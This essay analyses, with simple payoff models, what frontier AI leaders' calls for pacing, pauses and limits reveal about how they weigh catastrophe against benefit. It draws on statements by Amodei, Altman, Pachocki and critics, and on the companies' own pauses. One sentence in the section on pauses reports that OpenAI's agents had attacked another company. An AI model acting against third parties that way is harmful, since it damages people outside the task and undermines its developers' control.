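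A developer could want this option even if it would refuse to use it today. With the same example values, suppose the developer thinks there is a 90 percent chance that the danger is 10 percent and a 10 percent chance that it is 25 percent. Racing is worth about 0.7 on average and a permanent halt is worth 0, so the developer prefers to race and is in deadlock. If it could learn the true danger first and halt everybody only if it were 25 percent, its expected payoff would rise to about 1.3.

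Some signatories wanted more than an option. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that developers must coordinate a slowdown in order to survive. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Both could sign the statement as worded, so a signature doesn't show which kind of restraint a person prefers.

The signatures also don't show what most employees think. By the first evening, 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google DeepMind. People who hadn't signed may have disagreed, been busy or not heard about the effort. thezvi thinks the organisers concentrated on senior staff, and he points out that xAI was conspicuously missing.

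### How little a short delay demands

In September, Amodei argued that companies must slow the improvement of their models, though without halting training or technical progress. He wrote that an "extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time to work on alignment. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Bostrom argues for pausing late on similar grounds.

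Altman agreed. Bloomberg had already reported that he told his staff OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading companies, according to Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* quotes him distinguishing pacing from stopping and saying that pacing would be "well worth" its cost.

The formula for delay shows that this preference requires little. The table gives the risk that a joint delay must reach to be better than racing now, at a discount rate of 5 percent. The first developer has the usual example values, and the second sees no value in a world without advanced AI.

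| Joint delay | Example developer, 10% risk now | No value without AI, 10% risk now | No value without AI, 25% risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | just under 10% | 9.7% | 24.7% |
| 1 year | 9.8% | 5.4% | 21.2% |
| 2 years | 9.7% | 0.5% | 17.1% |
| 5 years | 9.1% | impossible | 3.7% |

The example developer would reject a permanent ban at a 10 percent risk, yet would accept a two-year delay that cut the risk by only a third of a percentage point. Even the developer that sees no value in a world without AI would wait two years if this lowered the risk from 25 to 17 percent. When Amodei says he wants an extra year or two and that it would greatly reduce the risk, we learn that he expects a lot from safety research, but we learn almost nothing about how bad he thinks a catastrophe would be compared with success.

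Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, disputes that expectation. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, try hard to negotiate with China, and resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless. If he is right, a delay of a year or two might add little safety, and a developer that prefers racing to a ban would have less reason to accept such a delay.

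### What they say about a permanent halt

In his November essay, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. The concern about authoritarian states would disappear if they stopped too. The other two reasons would still count against a universal ban, because the benefits raise the average prize and his belief in safety lowers the expected danger.

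thezvi would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it included everyone who matters. He presumes that Amodei would still oppose it. If so, the ratios for a permanent halt put a limit on his values. If he puts the danger of a race at 25 percent, he must think catastrophe less than three times as bad as the average prize is good. A lower estimate would allow a higher ratio, and we don't know his q.

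Amodei's account of AI's benefits suggests that he expects them to be large. In the September essay he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable 50 years ago. A person who thinks of AI mainly as a source of cures could reasonably accept a considerable risk, as in Bostrom's calculations, but this is a better explanation of why Amodei would oppose a ban than of why Anthropic races.

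Amodei's fear of authoritarian states explains the racing, but its effect on his view of a joint halt depends on his chance of winning. Suppose that a safe victory is worth 10, an authoritarian rival's safe victory −30, catastrophe −40 and a permanent halt 0. For a developer with a 90 percent chance of winning, a race that avoids catastrophe is worth 6 on average, so the developer prefers a halt if the chance of catastrophe is above 13 percent. With an 80 percent chance of winning, the average falls to 2 and the threshold to 5 percent. Below 75 percent, the average is negative and the developer prefers a halt however safe the technology is. The more Amodei fears that China might win, the more he should want a ban that China would keep.

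His view of how likely that is depends on the size of the American lead, and observers disagree about how large it is. Alberto, a writer on AI, writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China is too far behind for a slowdown to threaten Western dominance, but Axios reports that Chinese open models are closing the gap.

On the same day as Amodei's November essay, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, made what sounds like a stronger commitment. They wrote that OpenAI "would rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control over the future to do so, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. This compares a permanent halt with a certain loss of control, so anyone who thinks losing control is worse than having no superintelligence would agree, including someone willing to run a 25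 percent risk. The same applies to Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, because in the basic model a developer that is sure of catastrophe loses nothing by stopping alone.

### What racing and pausing reveal

Bove (2026), in *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*, quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who believes that each head of a leading AI company "wants to disarm". He says none of them can do it alone, because competitors would overtake the company and investors would remove its leader. If that is true, these executives may value S even less than their companies do, since they would also lose their jobs. A law that bound every company would remove much of that pressure, which gives them a personal reason to support one.

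Others are less charitable because the companies have kept building. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* mentions a report in The Washington Post that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had continued to release advanced models after calling for a slowdown. These releases don't show that their leaders oppose one, because a developer whose rivals are racing can only choose between racing too (P) and holding back alone (S), and players in all three games rank P above S. The choice would be evidence of how they value mutual restraint (R) only if a joint slowdown were on offer.

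The companies have also slowed down by themselves, which is harder to explain. Altman said the Hugging Face incident had forced OpenAI to pause model training. In September, the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work. It says it did so at a "real competitive cost" and without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that OpenAI stopped a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security sprint.

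Anthropic postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next main model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had caused it. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), dozens of engineers had already moved from improving capabilities to safety-related work, and more than 100 other employees were moving. Smaller research projects continued. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was dissatisfied with progress on security by January.

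The simplest model, in which a developer never holds back while its rival races, assumes that holding back means giving up any chance of the prize. A pause of a few weeks gives up only part of that chance. Suppose two developers with the example values have even odds of winning and the danger is 15 percent. For each of them, lowering the danger by one percentage point is worth giving up nearly seven points of its chance of winning. Either would therefore pause alone for safety work that slightly lowered the danger, as long as it didn't lose too much ground. It could do this in any of the three games, so these pauses don't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic would accept a joint halt.

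The pauses suggest that the companies think some of the danger comes from their own systems. If all of it came from rivals, pausing to improve their own safety would achieve nothing. OpenAI had an especially clear reason to think so after its agents had attacked another company.

### How much they offered to give up

Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future models. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) writes that the offer is so inadequate it nearly leaves him speechless. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres per hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading the new essay, he thinks slowing to 85 would have been a more accurate comparison.

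Lifland's estimates partly support this complaint. In his model, a 14-day wait applied throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. He expects the six-week pretraining delay to put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. These are medians from a very uncertain forecast, but the delays would be short even if they were several times longer than estimated.

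Amodei acknowledges that the 14-day wait is a small first step and an experiment. He wants the law to require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and most other office work by 3.5 to 5 months. The proposal is better evidence on the preference condition than Anthropic's own wait, because it would bind every company subject to American law. A company in a deadlock over even a short delay would oppose it. Still, as the table shows, a developer with almost any values would accept a delay of a few months if it lowered the danger by two or three percentage points.

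OpenAI's proposals could go further, but they are less definite. On 22 November, Pachocki suggested that all developers commit to common limits on capability until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Altman endorsed the idea and that Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it would take effect. Depending on those details, the proposal could stop development for years, if models reached the limit next month and monitoring proved difficult, or have no effect now, if no model would reach the limit for a decade. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* had warned in October that it would be hard to get all the leading developers to agree on how to pace.

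### Who gains from a slowdown

These statements may also be good for business. Anthropic went public on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion, the largest public offering in history according to UA.News. Alberto notes that some people read the September essay as marketing ahead of the listing, though he prefers to take Amodei at his word. Amodei says that many recruits join Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down.

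A slowdown could also protect the companies that are already ahead. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing commercial advantage or the American lead. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a leader is especially willing to accept a pause that preserves its lead, even if it isn't very worried about catastrophe. Rules can have a similar effect. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all proposed outside testing of advanced models in 2026, and that critics fear rules that entrench the largest companies. Startups have fewer lawyers and technical staff to handle complicated certification.

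A company that profits from a joint slowdown has a higher R, so it prefers restraint more strongly, whatever its reasons. Self-interest therefore doesn't make the statements false, but it does make them weaker evidence of how the speakers weigh catastrophe against success. A leader who wants to freeze the market and one who fears extinction might sign the same proposal, but they would probably disagree about a treaty that let rivals catch up.

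Some of the companies' actions are harder to explain by profit. OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, although it considers the figures commercially sensitive. Publishing them would help others check whether OpenAI was keeping to an agreed limit, so the decision makes more sense for a company that hopes for an agreement than for one that is only talking about it. But OpenAI gives up much less by publishing the figures than it would by pausing for a long time, and they may also attract customers and investors.

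A developer risks little by asking for a joint slowdown when nobody expects governments to grant it. Alberto reports that President Trump rejected the idea in September, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI development. The request became slightly riskier after the Democrats won the midterm elections, because their gains could renew efforts to write AI safety rules, according to The Straits Times. A company's lobbying on a bill that could pass, with a fixed limit and a date, would be much better evidence of its preferences than an essay.
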